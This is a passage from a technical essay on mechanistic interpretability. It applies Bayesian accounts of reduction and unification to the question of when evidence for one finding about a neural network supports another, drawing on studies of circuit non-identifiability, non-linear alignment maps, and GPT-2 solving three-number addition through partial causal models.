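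Every factor is at most 1, so support shrinks as it passes along the chain, and a factor of zero stops it. A single negative factor turns the support into evidence against the finding at the end of the chain. For example, a researcher who believes that each unit carries only one variable will treat evidence that a unit carries X as evidence that it does not carry Y.

Tešić also proves that, when the links are positive, evidence for the molecular theory adds to any support the gas law already has from its own tests. The two theories are then more likely to both be true than they were before the reduction, as are A and B in the worked example (0.4 compared with 0.36).

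### Correlation without identity

On this account, a bridge law need not state an identity. A physicist can accept that temperature and average kinetic energy always vary together without accepting that temperature *is* average kinetic energy. Tešić notes that the identity would simplify things by leaving the physicist with one quantity instead of two, but that this is a bonus on the account. The main aims are to make the two theories consistent and to let evidence for each support the other.

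This counts against Friedman's view that support transfers only when scientists take the reduction literally. The formula for the gain includes the probability of the bridge law, but no term for whether that law states an identity. An identity implies the correlation, so it can't be more probable than the correlation. A physicist who relies only on the correlation can therefore use a value of b at least as high.

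Friedman's objection to embeddings still applies when the two claims may use different maps. A bridge law rules this out by specifying the map, for example by matching each temperature to a particular average energy. Support can therefore transfer between claims through a map weaker than an identity, as long as both use the same map.

### Findings that carry information about each other

A joint model can also make two findings informative about each other without implying either of them. Myrvold argues in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* that this is one important way a theory unifies phenomena that seemed unrelated.

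One of his examples is Mars, which takes 1.88 years to go round the sky and appears to move backwards every 2.14 years. In Copernicus's system, the backward motion occurs when the Earth overtakes Mars. The Earth completes one circuit a year and Mars completes 0.532, so the Earth gains 0.468 of a circuit a year and overtakes Mars every 2.14 years. Someone who accepts the system and knows the first number can calculate the second. In the basic version of Ptolemy's system, Mars moves on a small circle whose centre travels around a larger one. An astronomer can set the two speeds separately, so knowing the first number isn't enough to calculate the second.

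Myrvold measures the information that A carries about B as I(A, B) = log₂[P(B given A)/P(B)]. He defines the degree to which a hypothesis h unifies A and B as the amount of this information if h is true, minus the amount without assuming h. He then shows that the support for h from both facts has three parts:

support from A and B together = support from A + support from B + unification of A and B by h

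Suppose M is the hypothesis that a 12-layer network reads a sum from the same layer for two tasks, without specifying which layer. Finding A is that the network reads the sum from layer 7 for the first task, and finding B is that it does so for the second. Each has a probability of 1/12 whether or not M is true, so neither alone is evidence for M. If M is false, A and B are independent. If M has a probability of 0.2, learning A raises the probability of B from 0.083 to 0.267, because there is a 0.2 chance that the two layers must match. Learning both raises the probability of M from 0.2 to 0.75, entirely because the findings agree on the layer.

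The plural-verb model, by contrast, implies both findings, so once M is certain, learning A does not change the probability of B. A and B each give M 0.737 bits of support, but together they give it only 1.322 bits, which is 0.152 less than the sum. By Myrvold's measure, then, this M does not unify them. Niiniluoto (2016) argues in *Unification and Confirmation* that there are two legitimate kinds of unification, which he calls linking up and screening off. He illustrates screening off with an example from the philosopher Marc Lange. A doctor who sees a certain rash suspects lupus, and therefore also expects inflammation around the lungs. Once she knows that the patient has lupus, the rash gives her no further evidence about the inflammation.

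While M is uncertain, evidence for A can support B in both ways. Once M is well established, the plural-verb model makes B nearly certain by itself, so further evidence for A hardly matters. The shared-layer model still doesn't specify the layer, so evidence about one task still indicates which layer computes the sum for the other.

Myrvold (2016), in *On the Evidential Import of Unification*, argues that tracing phenomena to a common origin gives a hypothesis no support beyond what mutual information provides. Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid (2025), in *Unification and Surprise*, reply that his analysis takes too narrow a view of what counts as evidence. The dispute changes little for the worked example, because A and B each support M on either view.

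A model can also be made to look unified by adding an assumption that links its findings. Ptolemy's full system tied the motion of each planet on its small circle to the position of the Sun. With that condition, the period of Mars does fix the interval between its backward motions. But Myrvold points out that this is one special case among the many arrangements the basic system allows, so it should start with a much lower probability. The same applies to a model of a network that includes a special clause only to make two findings agree. Niiniluoto discusses a simpler case, found by Lange, in which the bare statement "if A, then B" unifies A and B by Myrvold's measure but explains neither. To rule out such cases, Niiniluoto requires a hypothesis that is logically independent of the findings. The shared-layer model meets this requirement because it makes a claim about where the network stores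 the sum.

Niiniluoto also shows why a new kind of finding usually supports a model more than repeating an old one. If M implies a result, then M's probability after the result is observed is its previous probability divided by the probability the researcher had given the result. Suppose M has a probability of 0.30. After many successful tests of A, she expects the next one to succeed with probability 0.95, so another success raises M's probability only to about 0.32. If M also implies a new kind of finding, which she expected with probability 0.6, observing it would raise M's probability to 0.50.

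### Where the transfer stops

A can support M, and M can imply B, without A supporting B. Niiniluoto explains, following the philosopher Carl Hempel, that if support always carried over from M to B, any statement would support any other. For example, if A and B are unrelated findings and M is the statement "A and B", then evidence for A makes M more probable, and M implies B, but the evidence does not make B more probable.

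If A and B are independent and each has a probability of 0.6, this M starts at 0.36. The experiment with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises A to 0.93 and M to 0.56, but B stays at 0.6. M becomes more probable only because A does. The same can happen with a serious model of a network that has one component for grammar and another for arithmetic. If the two components share no assumption, successful tests of the grammar component make the whole model more probable without making the arithmetic component any more credible. A researcher who wants to use evidence for one finding to support another therefore has to identify the assumption on which both depend.

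Transferred support also doesn't remove the cost of believing many things at once. McCain and Poston (2024), in *Explanatory Reasoning and Informativeness*, set out the rule for adding a belief q to a set of beliefs:

P(old beliefs and q) = P(old beliefs) × P(q given the old beliefs)

The last factor is at most 1, so a conjunction is never more probable than any of its parts. After the experiment on layer 5, A has a probability of 0.93 and B of 0.655, but the probability that both are true is 0.62. If twenty findings are independent and each has a probability of 0.95, the probability that all are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. On average, one of the twenty is false. The same arithmetic applies when researchers read a whole game board with a separate probe for each square. If the findings depend on one another, the probability that all twenty are true can be as high as 0.95, when they are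 either all true or all false, or as low as zero, when exactly one of them must be false.

Van Fraassen went further, arguing that a theory's extra information is no reason to believe it, since a theory is never more probable than any part of it. McCain and Poston reply that, by the same reasoning, no one should ever add an uncertain belief, even one with a probability of 0.98. That reply is fair, but the inequality still matters when choosing what to rely on. In the worked example, the joint model M has a probability of 0.31, half the probability that A and B are both true. An engineer who needs only those two findings has no reason to rely on M as well.

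McCain and Poston also distinguish how probable a claim is from how much evidence supports it. Someone with overwhelming statistical evidence that smoking causes cancer may not become more confident after learning how it does so. But if some of the data turned out to be fabricated, the causal explanation would still support the belief. A joint model can protect a finding in the same way. If a test of B proves faulty, B's probability falls back to the 0.655 it has through A and M.

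### What can serve as a bridge law in a network

The philosophical accounts are about scientific theories, so they apply to networks only by analogy. A bridge law for two findings would connect the part of the network one finding is about with the part the other is about.

Evidence for one finding most simply supports another when the two share an alignment. In the earlier network with the warning flag, unit u computes X + Y, unit w copies it, and u alone controls the flag. If one team studies the answer, another studies the flag, and both align the sum with u, then the first team's evidence that u carries the sum also supports the second team's finding, because both findings assume that it does.

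If one team uses u and the other uses w, they also need the claim that w always equals u. This correlation between two different units is enough to transfer evidence about what can be read from u, because a probe that reads the sum from u with 98% accuracy will read it from w with the same accuracy. It is not enough to transfer evidence from interventions, because only overwriting u can turn on the flag.

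For findings about interventions, the bridge law has to cover what happens when researchers change one of the parts. An identity between u and w does this, because changing one is changing the other. A causal statement also does this, such as the statement that a change to u affects w but a change to w does not affect u. Literal reduction is therefore sufficient but not necessary for transferring evidence about interventions.

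A joint intervention can test a proposed connection directly. Suppose a network is meant to add X, Y and Z, with one part representing P = X + Y and another representing Z. A researcher runs it on 1 + 2 + 3, but replaces the first part's value with its value from a run where P is 9, and the second part's value with its value from a run where Z is 7. If the network adds the values from these two parts, it should output 16. That output would raise the probability of the connection (b in Tešić's formula), at least for the values tested.

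A failure can show that two findings are not connected. Of the two researchers who studied the unit h = X + Y, one would set h to 1 to make X equal 1, and the other would set h to 1 to make Y equal 1. If they follow both instructions, h and the output are still 1, but the output should be 2 when X and Y are both 1. Each instruction works separately, but the researchers cannot use the two findings to set both variables.

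Researchers can also derive the connection from the weights. If w has u as its only input, with a weight of 1 and no further processing, then w equals u on every input, including untested ones. The weights also show the direction of influence. In a network this small, b is close to 1.

In a large network, w would receive many other inputs, and a usable derivation would have to ignore the weak ones. Under the conditions that Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues place on added assumptions, a researcher who assumes that only the sum reaches w cannot cite her derivation as evidence that w carries the sum. She has to measure how much the ignored inputs contribute. If she measures this only on short prompts, the ignored inputs may still be large enough on long prompts to break the connection.

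## A small logic network with many valid explanations

Researchers can use evidence for one finding to support another only if they know which part of the network each finding is about. They usually identify that part by testing an alignment, which works only if few alignments pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations pass the usual tests in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Most of these networks had dozens or more passing explanations, and some had hundreds of thousands.

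### Two ways to search a network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Each network had two inputs, two hidden layers of k neurons, and one output for each function. The inputs were 0s and 1s with a little random noise, and training stopped once the mean squared error fell below 0.001 per function.

In the circuit-first search, the researchers listed the possible circuits, ran each one without the rest of the network, and kept those that made no errors. They then looked for a logic gate that each neuron in the circuit might compute. Activations vary continuously and a gate outputs only 0 or 1, so they chose a boundary for each neuron and counted activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0. Applying a neuron's gate to the values of the neurons that feed into it had to give that neuron's own value.

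The algorithm-first search starts with high-level models, in this case the 56 formulas of limited depth that express XOR using AND, OR and NOT. The researchers tried to align the intermediate steps of each formula with groups of neurons, and kept the alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. They counted only minimal alignments, to leave out redundant variants.

They report the results for two XOR networks with three neurons in each hidden layer:

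| | Network in the main example | Network in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits with no errors | 85 | 59 |
| Consistent interpretations of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Formulas that passed | 2 of the 2 tested | 4 of 56 |
| Alignments that passed | 159 | 12 |

Larger networks had more explanations. As k rose from 2 to 5, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. Training a network on several functions at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four functions, perhaps because computing more functions leaves fewer spare neurons.

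Such tiny networks may be a poor guide to language models, which learn far more tasks. Méloux and colleagues took one step towards realistic data by training a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 circuits that passed.

### Two explanations that give c and d different roles

One circuit from the appendix network has 24 interpretations. It uses four hidden neurons, which we can call a and b (in the first hidden layer) and c and d (in the second). Two of the interpretations agree that a is 1 unless both inputs are 1, that b is 1 only when both inputs are 0, and that c is 1 when the inputs are equal. They disagree about d and the output:

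- On the c-explanation, d computes "a or b", and the output is "not c". The output ignores d.
- On the d-explanation, d computes "a and not b", and the output copies d. The output ignores c.

| Inputs | a | b | c | d on the c-explanation | d on the d-explanation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

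Both explanations give the right output for every input. Neuron d can have two readings because its activation has three levels: highest when the inputs differ, intermediate when both are 0, and lowest when both are 1. A boundary at 0.777 groups the middle level with the highest, and a boundary at 0.987 groups it with the lowest.

Suppose a researcher runs the circuit on the inputs 0, 1 and replaces the activation of c with its value from a run on 0, 0, leaving d unchanged. If the c-explanation is right, the output changes to 0, and if the d-explanation is right, it stays at 1. The circuit can do only one of these, so at least one explanation is wrong about how it works. Both may be wrong, since the output neuron may add up contributions from c and d. Both explanations passed the circuit-first search because it checks only the values that arise when the circuit runs normally.

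Interventions would expose this conflict, but they don't always leave only one explanation. The algorithm-first search of the same network found two perfect alignments for the formula "(A or B) and not (A and B)". One places "A or B" in neuron a, and the other places it in a first-layer neuron outside the circuit. As with the two conflicting embeddings of a sample of gas, each alignment is a correct map, but "A or B" cannot be identical to both neurons.

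Many of the other rival explanations conflict less seriously. Some of the 24 interpretations swap the gates of a and b. The boundaries in the paper's data show that both neurons' activations fall as the number of 1s in the input rises, so each neuron carries a count with three levels, much like the earlier unit h = X + Y. Both ways of assigning the gates follow from a joint model in which a and b carry this count. Other interpretations differ only about what the output would be if c and d were both 0, which no input causes. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places, so their totals include pairs that a joint model could reconcile. However, their circuit-first search covered only gates located in single neurons, so it missed any spread over several.

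### Any algorithm in any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved a more general result about alignments. Researchers often transform a layer's activation before they match variables to its parts, as in the earlier example of rotating two tilted axes. They apply an invertible function φ to the activation, replace some of the resulting numbers with their values from another input, reverse φ, and let the network continue. Distributed alignment search learns φ by adjusting it until the network's outputs match those of the high-level model. Most researchers allow only linear functions, usually rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be linear.

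The theorem concerns what happens when φ can be any invertible function. Any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network, as far as interchange interventions can show, provided that five conditions hold:

1. The possible inputs form a list, possibly an infinite one, as strings of text do.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
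4. The steps of the algorithm fit into the network's layers in the right order.
5. The network gives the correct answers for the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable in practice, although the third can fail in some language models. They also prove that, ignoring rounding, the second almost always holds for transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with random weights.

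The first three conditions allow φ to work like a lookup table that identifies the input, because every input has its own activation. When a swap creates a new combination of numbers, the inverse of φ can map it to an activation that makes the network give the predicted answer. The map φ then performs the algorithm, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce every output.

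The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether training finds one, using a network that receives two pairs of items and reports whether the pairs are either both matching or both non-matching. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer for algorithms that compare the items in pairs, which suggests that the comparisons are harder to locate there. The drop disappeared with more flexible maps. For an algorithm that only stores the first item, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, which the researchers attribute to the maps still not being flexible enough.

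They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Ana and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to", which should continue with "Ana". The high-level model has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and so determines which name to output. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet flexible maps aligned the high-level model perfectly with *untrained* models of every size, whose weights were still random. In the largest model, the most flexible map was almost perfectly accurate throughout training, although the model began to master the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model.

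The untrained models cannot do the task, so they fail the theorem's fifth condition. The experiments therefore show that the problem also occurs in cases the theorem does not cover. An untrained network has learned nothing about names, so a perfect score on one is not evidence of a learned mechanism.

### What this means for combining findings

Passing the test shows that *some* permitted map makes the network match the high-level model, so two findings can pass under different maps. This is the conjunction problem from the gas example. In a neural network, researchers can measure how often it might arise. If 12 alignments pass for one XOR network, two teams can easily report different ones.

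If the maps are unrestricted, finding one alignment that covers both findings does not show that they fit together in the network. A high-level model containing both findings' variables is itself an algorithm, so it too has a perfect alignment if it meets the theorem's conditions. A joint alignment supports a joint model only if the permitted maps are restricted enough that the search for one could have failed.

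Similar reasoning limits how much support one finding can give another. If a flexible map fits an untrained network as easily as a trained one, a perfect score is about equally probable whether or not the network learned the algorithm. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the score barely supports the first finding and therefore adds almost no support for the second.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proves a related result about comparing two networks. If two interpretations count as equivalent whenever they match at *some* level of description, then any two networks with the same outputs have equivalent interpretations, however differently they work inside. The paper concludes that researchers have to fix the level of description first and restrict the alignments they accept. The corresponding step for two findings about one network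 is to publish the map along with the score, so that others can test a second finding under the same map.

### Restricting the maps

Researchers usually allow only linear maps, because many think that networks represent properties as directions in their activations. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe that a network represents the variable this way. Otherwise, they argue, researchers face a trade-off between accuracy and complexity, with no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Allowing only linear maps could also rule out real mechanisms. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, although it reports no known case of a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

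*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linearity does not exclude every spurious alignment either. Suppose part of a language model's activation consists of two numbers, g and s. The number g is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and the rest of the model ignores it. The number s controls the verb, which is plural if s is positive and singular if s is negative. "The man" gives (g, s) = (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" gives (1, −0.5), so both get a singular verb.

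A researcher now aligns a variable with the diagonal direction along which g and s increase equally. When she copies its value from "the woman" into a run on "the man", the activation becomes (0, 0.5) and the verb turns plural. This suggests that the subject's gender controls the verb's number. But the verb stays singular when she copies g alone, s alone, or both in full. The diagonal combines two directions that the model uses independently, so the intervention itself creates the apparent effect of gender on number.

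Sutter and colleagues produced this effect in Pythia-1B using a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two dimensions. Rotations alone had a weaker effect. They then studied a more plausible variable, whether to carry a one, in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. If the model represents this variable, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should change its answer from 91 to 81. They could not find such a variable with rotations alone, but they could with the slightly broader maps. Again, one direction separated the inputs and a perpendicular one changed the answer. Removing both directions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so addition seems to depend little on them, although language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

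The same kind of map gave a different result for genuine subject-verb agreement. Activations for singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and activations for plural subjects lay in the region that produces plural verbs. Researchers can therefore check a linear alignment by testing whether ordinary activations already lie where the high-level model predicts.

Another restriction is to accept only the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected for having one extra neuron. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example in which simplicity favors the wrong circuits. Two neurons, A and B, each copy an input X, and the output is "A or B". A circuit with only A reproduces every output, and so does a circuit with only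 B, so the two tie as the simplest explanation. But if X is 1 and a researcher sets A to 0, the real output remains 1 because of B, while the circuit with only A gives 0. Setting B to 0 rules out the circuit with only B in the same way. Only the circuit with both neurons passes both tests, and it is also the joint model that explains why each neuron is enough by itself.

### Testing on new inputs

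A map that works like a lookup table should fail on inputs it has not seen. In the 2025 experiments by Sutter and colleagues, flexible maps still worked on new sentences made from familiar names, but their accuracy was low when the test sentences used a completely different set of names. New inputs can therefore expose a bad map, but new sentences may not be enough if they reuse familiar names.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* makes generalisation central to its reply. It compares the theorem with arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements any computation. The paper accepts that a network can implement an algorithm in this minimal sense, because the map gives researchers control over the output. But a good explanation has to do more, and in particular it should help predict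 what the network will do in new cases. For example, a child might be shown two shapes and two faces, and correctly judge whether the pairs are both matching or both mismatched. If we explain this by a general comparison of "same" and "different", we expect the child to manage with arrows too. Similarly, an alignment found with shapes and faces should assign the right values for arrows.

But success on new inputs doesn't show what a part of the network represents. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons that helped a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, choose the right capital city from two options. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27% on the original questions and 24% on ten new ones, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Yavuz also replaced the neurons' activations with those from other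 capital-city questions, and the answers barely changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question. The model relies on these neurons, but the tests gave no evidence that they carry information about any particular city.

### Accepting several explanations

Méloux and colleagues consider it reasonable to hold that someone who wants only to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. They note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different entities but make the same predictions. The c-explanation and the d-explanation, however, make different predictions about what happens when a researcher changes c, and an engineer who wants to control the output needs to know which neuron to change. Switching between explanations according to the input, as Pîslar and colleagues do with partial models, would not help her, because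 these two make different predictions for the same input.

Yavuz also found alternative groups of neurons in three larger language models, using two-step questions such as one that goes from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. Copying 12 neurons' activations from a question about the first step made the model rank "France" above "Paris", or the equivalent, in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two groups that shared no neurons could each do this alone, judging by the model's relative scores for the two answers. Such alternatives were more common when the model was initially less confident, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the results. The effects carried over to rephrased questions but were much weaker on other two-step questions.

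How much such alternatives matter for combining findings depends on whether they are interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs for a fixed task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found circuits that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable. Both results may be right, because the studies varied different things.

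If two circuits are interchangeable, researchers who used different ones can restate both findings in terms of either circuit. They still need to check that the circuits are interchangeable for the effects they care about, since the earlier units u and w were interchangeable for the answer but not for the warning flag. If the circuits are not interchangeable, the researchers have to choose one circuit and repeat at least one of the tests on it. The same applies to findings about features when two training runs of a sparse autoencoder produce different dictionaries.

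## GPT-2 adding three numbers by switching between partial models

Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three whole numbers from 1 to 10. The network solved the task perfectly, but in its middle layers no informative account of the intermediate steps held for all 1,000 possible inputs. Several high-level models each fit part of its behaviour, so the researchers assigned different inputs to different models, using the kind of switch described earlier.

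### Seven candidate models

Each candidate has one intermediate variable, P, and an output, O. The candidates differ only in what P stands for:

| P | O | State of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y or Z (three models) | P plus the other two numbers | One number is still separate |
| X + Y, Y + Z or X + Z (three models) | P plus the remaining number | Two numbers have been added |
| X + Y + Z (one model) | P | The sum is complete |

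All seven models give the right answer to every sum, so only interventions can distinguish them. More than one can correctly describe the same layer. If a layer holds X + Y in one place and Z in another, P = X + Y and P = Z both describe it.

### Searching for the place that carries P

To test a candidate, researchers need to know which part of the layer carries P. Pîslar and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced for variables that are spread over many units. For the model P = X + Y, with 4 + 2 + 8 as the base input and 5 + 6 + 1 as the source, the search works as follows:

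1. Run the network on both inputs and record the layer's activation.
2. Rotate both activations. This gives 4,608 new coordinates, each a mixture of the old ones.
3. Replace 256 of the base's new coordinates with the source's, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Compare the answer with the high-level model's prediction. P is 11 in the source, so the answer should be 11 + 8 = 19.

The search then adjusts the rotation to make 19 more probable, without changing the network, and repeats this over many pairs of inputs. The result is the set of 256 directions that best carries P, and its score is the interchange intervention accuracy. Pîslar and colleagues ran this search for each model at each of the 12 layers. Using 64 or 128 directions gave similar results.

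Geiger and colleagues showed that the method can find structure that a search over whole neurons misses. In a network that checks whether two comparisons give the same result, it located both comparisons with up to 100% accuracy, while the best alignment with whole neurons reached 73%. On small untrained networks, the method did no better than chance, but its accuracy rose when the layer had far more units than the input had numbers. Rotations are much more restrictive than the unrestricted maps discussed earlier, but in a large layer they can still produce some spurious alignments.

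### From separate numbers to the total

Up to layer 4, the search could locate X, Y and Z separately. By layer 11, it could not locate any of them or the sum of any two. This failure shows that the search could not make every model fit every layer. Between these layers the scores changed gradually, and the models P = X + Y and P = Z scored better than the other partial models. Pîslar and colleagues think X + Y had an advantage because GPT-2 processes its input from left to right, so at Y it can use X but not yet Z.

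The model P = X + Y + Z, which Pîslar and colleagues call the trivial model, scored perfectly at every layer, including early ones where the network had probably not added anything. Suppose an early layer holds X, Y and Z along three separate directions. Copying all three from a run on 5 + 6 + 1 into another run changes the answer to 12, as the model predicts. The model passes this test whether the layer holds the total or only the numbers needed to calculate it. Its score therefore shows that 256 directions are enough to carry everything the answer depends on, but does not reveal any intermediate step.

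The same ambiguity affects P = X + Y, because directions that hold X and Y separately would also pass. Geiger and colleagues devised a check for this, which searches the subspace for a smaller one that carries only one of the ingredients. They applied it to BERT, an older language model that they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. One subspace seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", with 100% accuracy. But inside it they found the identities of the individual words with 97% to 98% accuracy, so the network had stored the two words and not yet the relation between them. In the comparison network, the same check stayed near chance, so that network did seem to represent the comparison itself. Pîslar and colleagues do not report this check for their sums.

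The scores for X + Y and Z are also linked by the way interventions work. Copying Z's directions from a source into a base produces the same activation as copying all the other directions from the base into the source, and the two high-level models predict the same answer for that activation. So if some directions carry Z with 90% accuracy, the rest of the layer carries X + Y with 90% accuracy. The measured scores can differ because the search allowed only 256 directions for each variable. It is still unsurprising that these two models did best together, since both would be correct if the layer kept Z separate from whatever it had done with X and Y.

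### Assigning inputs to models

In the combined models of Pîslar and colleagues, each input activates one model's intermediate variable, and the variables of the other models take an empty value. In their illustration, the network adds X and Y first when X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first when X is 4 to 6, and adds everything at once when X is larger:

| Input | X + Y | Y + Z | X + Y + Z | Output |
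|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 4 | 7 | empty | empty | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| 5, 5, 4 | empty | 9 | empty | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| 8, 5, 4 | empty | empty | 17 | 17 |

In the experiments, an algorithm chose the groups. For each model, it linked every pair of inputs with a weight of 1 if swaps succeeded in both directions, 0.5 if they succeeded in one, and 0 if they failed in both. The average weight within a group is the model's accuracy on that group. The algorithm started with the best-connected inputs and added more as long as the accuracy stayed at or above a chosen threshold. It assigned the largest group to its model and repeated the process on the remaining inputs. Inputs that no model could explain well enough went to the trivial model.

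Earlier work such as *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) looked for the largest group of inputs in which every swap succeeded. Pîslar and colleagues consider that too rigid, and their threshold lets researchers choose how much error to accept. They call the accuracy a hypothesis reaches its faithfulness, and the share of inputs it assigns to non-trivial models its strength. Requiring higher faithfulness usually lowers strength.

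Strength is the share of inputs a model explains, but the evidence for it comes from pairs of inputs. If a combined model explains 80% of the inputs, split equally between two groups, it has been tested only on swaps within each group, which make up 2 × 0.4² = 32% of all pairs. A single model that explains 80% of the inputs has to account for 64% of the pairs.

### Results for arithmetic and logic

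For the arithmetic task, Pîslar and colleagues combined models at layer 7, in the middle of the transition. At thresholds from 0.9 to 1.0, the combinations explained more inputs than the individual models. For example, combining the X + Y model with either the X model or the Y model explained more inputs than any of the three alone, and combining all the models explained the most. At a threshold of 0.8, the advantage disappeared.

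The second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". Each expression has an outer operator OP₁, an operator OP₂ applied to X, and an operator OP₃ applied to Y. Each operator either negates or does nothing, and the connective is "and" or "or", which gives 64 inputs. A network could work from the inside out, first computing X′, the value of X after OP₂. Or it could first move the outer negation inside the brackets, turning the example into "X or not Y", and then compute V, the value of X after both OP₂ and OP₁.

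With perfect faithfulness required at layer 10, the results were:

| Models combined | Explained by each model alone | Explained by the combination |
|---|---|---|
| X and X′ | 50% or less | 75% |
| OP₂ and X′ | 50% or less | 75% |
| OP₂ and V | less than 50% | 88% |

At a threshold of 0.8, every individual model already explained all the inputs.

These numbers are less impressive when compared with a simple baseline. Many swaps in this task should leave the answer unchanged, so an intervention that does nothing can appear to succeed. X is true on 32 of the 64 inputs. Swapping X between any two of these should not change the answer, so an intervention that does nothing gives the model P = X a perfect score on them. Of the 32 inputs on which X is false, 16 have the same value of X′, so the intervention also gives the model P = X′ a perfect score on those 16. Together the two models would appear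 to explain 48 of the 64 inputs, or 75%. The same calculation gives 75% for OP₂ and X′.

Scores of 50% and 75% cannot show that the learned alignments have an effect, although the baseline doesn't rule one out. The result for OP₂ and V is better evidence, since 88% is 56 inputs and the baseline is also 48. The 0.8 threshold is also low, because doing nothing matches the predictions of X, OP₂, X′ and V on 75% of all pairs.

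Arithmetic is a stricter test because two random inputs have the same X only a tenth of the time, so a useless intervention could give the model P = X a perfect score on only 10% of the inputs. The same is true of P = X + Y. This makes the gains in arithmetic harder to attribute to useless interventions.

### Whether the groups are a finding about the network

Pîslar and colleagues conclude from the middle-layer scores that the network represents different quantities for different inputs. This could explain the partial accuracy, but a network that treats every input the same way can also produce such scores.

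Suppose a layer holds two numbers, a = X + 0.8Y and c = Z + 0.2Y, and the rest of the network adds them and rounds the result. A researcher tests a model in which P = X + Y, aligning P with a. When she copies the value of a from a source input into the run on a base input, c still contains 0.2 times the base's Y. The sum therefore differs from the model's prediction by 0.2 times the difference between the source's Y and the base's Y. Rounding removes this error if the two values of Y differ by no more than 2, which happens in 44% of pairs.

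She now finds a group of inputs on which P = X + Y is perfectly accurate, the 300 where Y is 4, 5 or 6. With the same alignment, P = X is perfectly accurate among inputs that share a single value of Y, such as the 100 where Y is 9. The combined model explains 40% of the inputs, compared with 30% and 10% for the two models alone. However, one high-level model, with P = X + 0.8Y and O = P + 0.2Y + Z, predicts every swap. The network neither adds X and Y nor keeps X separate, though the combined model implies that it does each for some inputs.

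There is no evidence that GPT-2 blends its inputs in this way. But Pîslar and colleagues stress that the network moves between stages gradually, and blending would be one way to do that.

The arithmetic experiment did not test its groups on separate inputs. The algorithm chose the groups using swaps among all 1,000 inputs, and the reported accuracy came from the same swaps, so a group that meets a threshold of 0.95 does so by construction. In later work, Li and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which group a new input belongs to. In their logic task, one classifier used the truth values of o1, o2 and o3, and another used features from a sparse autoencoder. Both predicted the groups well and mostly agreed with each other, so the division was not due to chance in which inputs were sampled.

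An interpretation can pass this check and still be wrong. In the blended network, Y predicts the groups perfectly. Li and colleagues also tested a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B that was meant to represent the language spoken in a city. Its overall accuracy was 14.3%, but it reached about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. A classifier predicted the groups with 90% accuracy. But swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should not change anything, so success within the group is weak evidence that the subspace represents language. Li and colleagues conclude that it does not represent language in general.

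Failed swaps can be more informative. In the blended network, the error grows steadily with the difference in Y. Before rounding, swapping between inputs with Y = 5 and Y = 8 produces an error of 0.6, and swapping between Y = 1 and Y = 10 produces an error of 1.8. If the network instead changed its method at a boundary, the error should depend mainly on whether the two inputs lie on opposite sides of it. Researchers could check this in GPT-2 by recording how far each wrong total is from the predicted one.

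They could also allow a single model to have several groups. In the blended network, P = X + Y fits perfectly within each of four groups, where Y is 1 to 3, 4 to 6, 7 to 9, or 10. Together these groups cover all the inputs. If one model with two groups explains as many inputs as two models with one group each, the improvement comes from dividing the inputs and is not evidence for a second variable.

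### From a boundary to a variable

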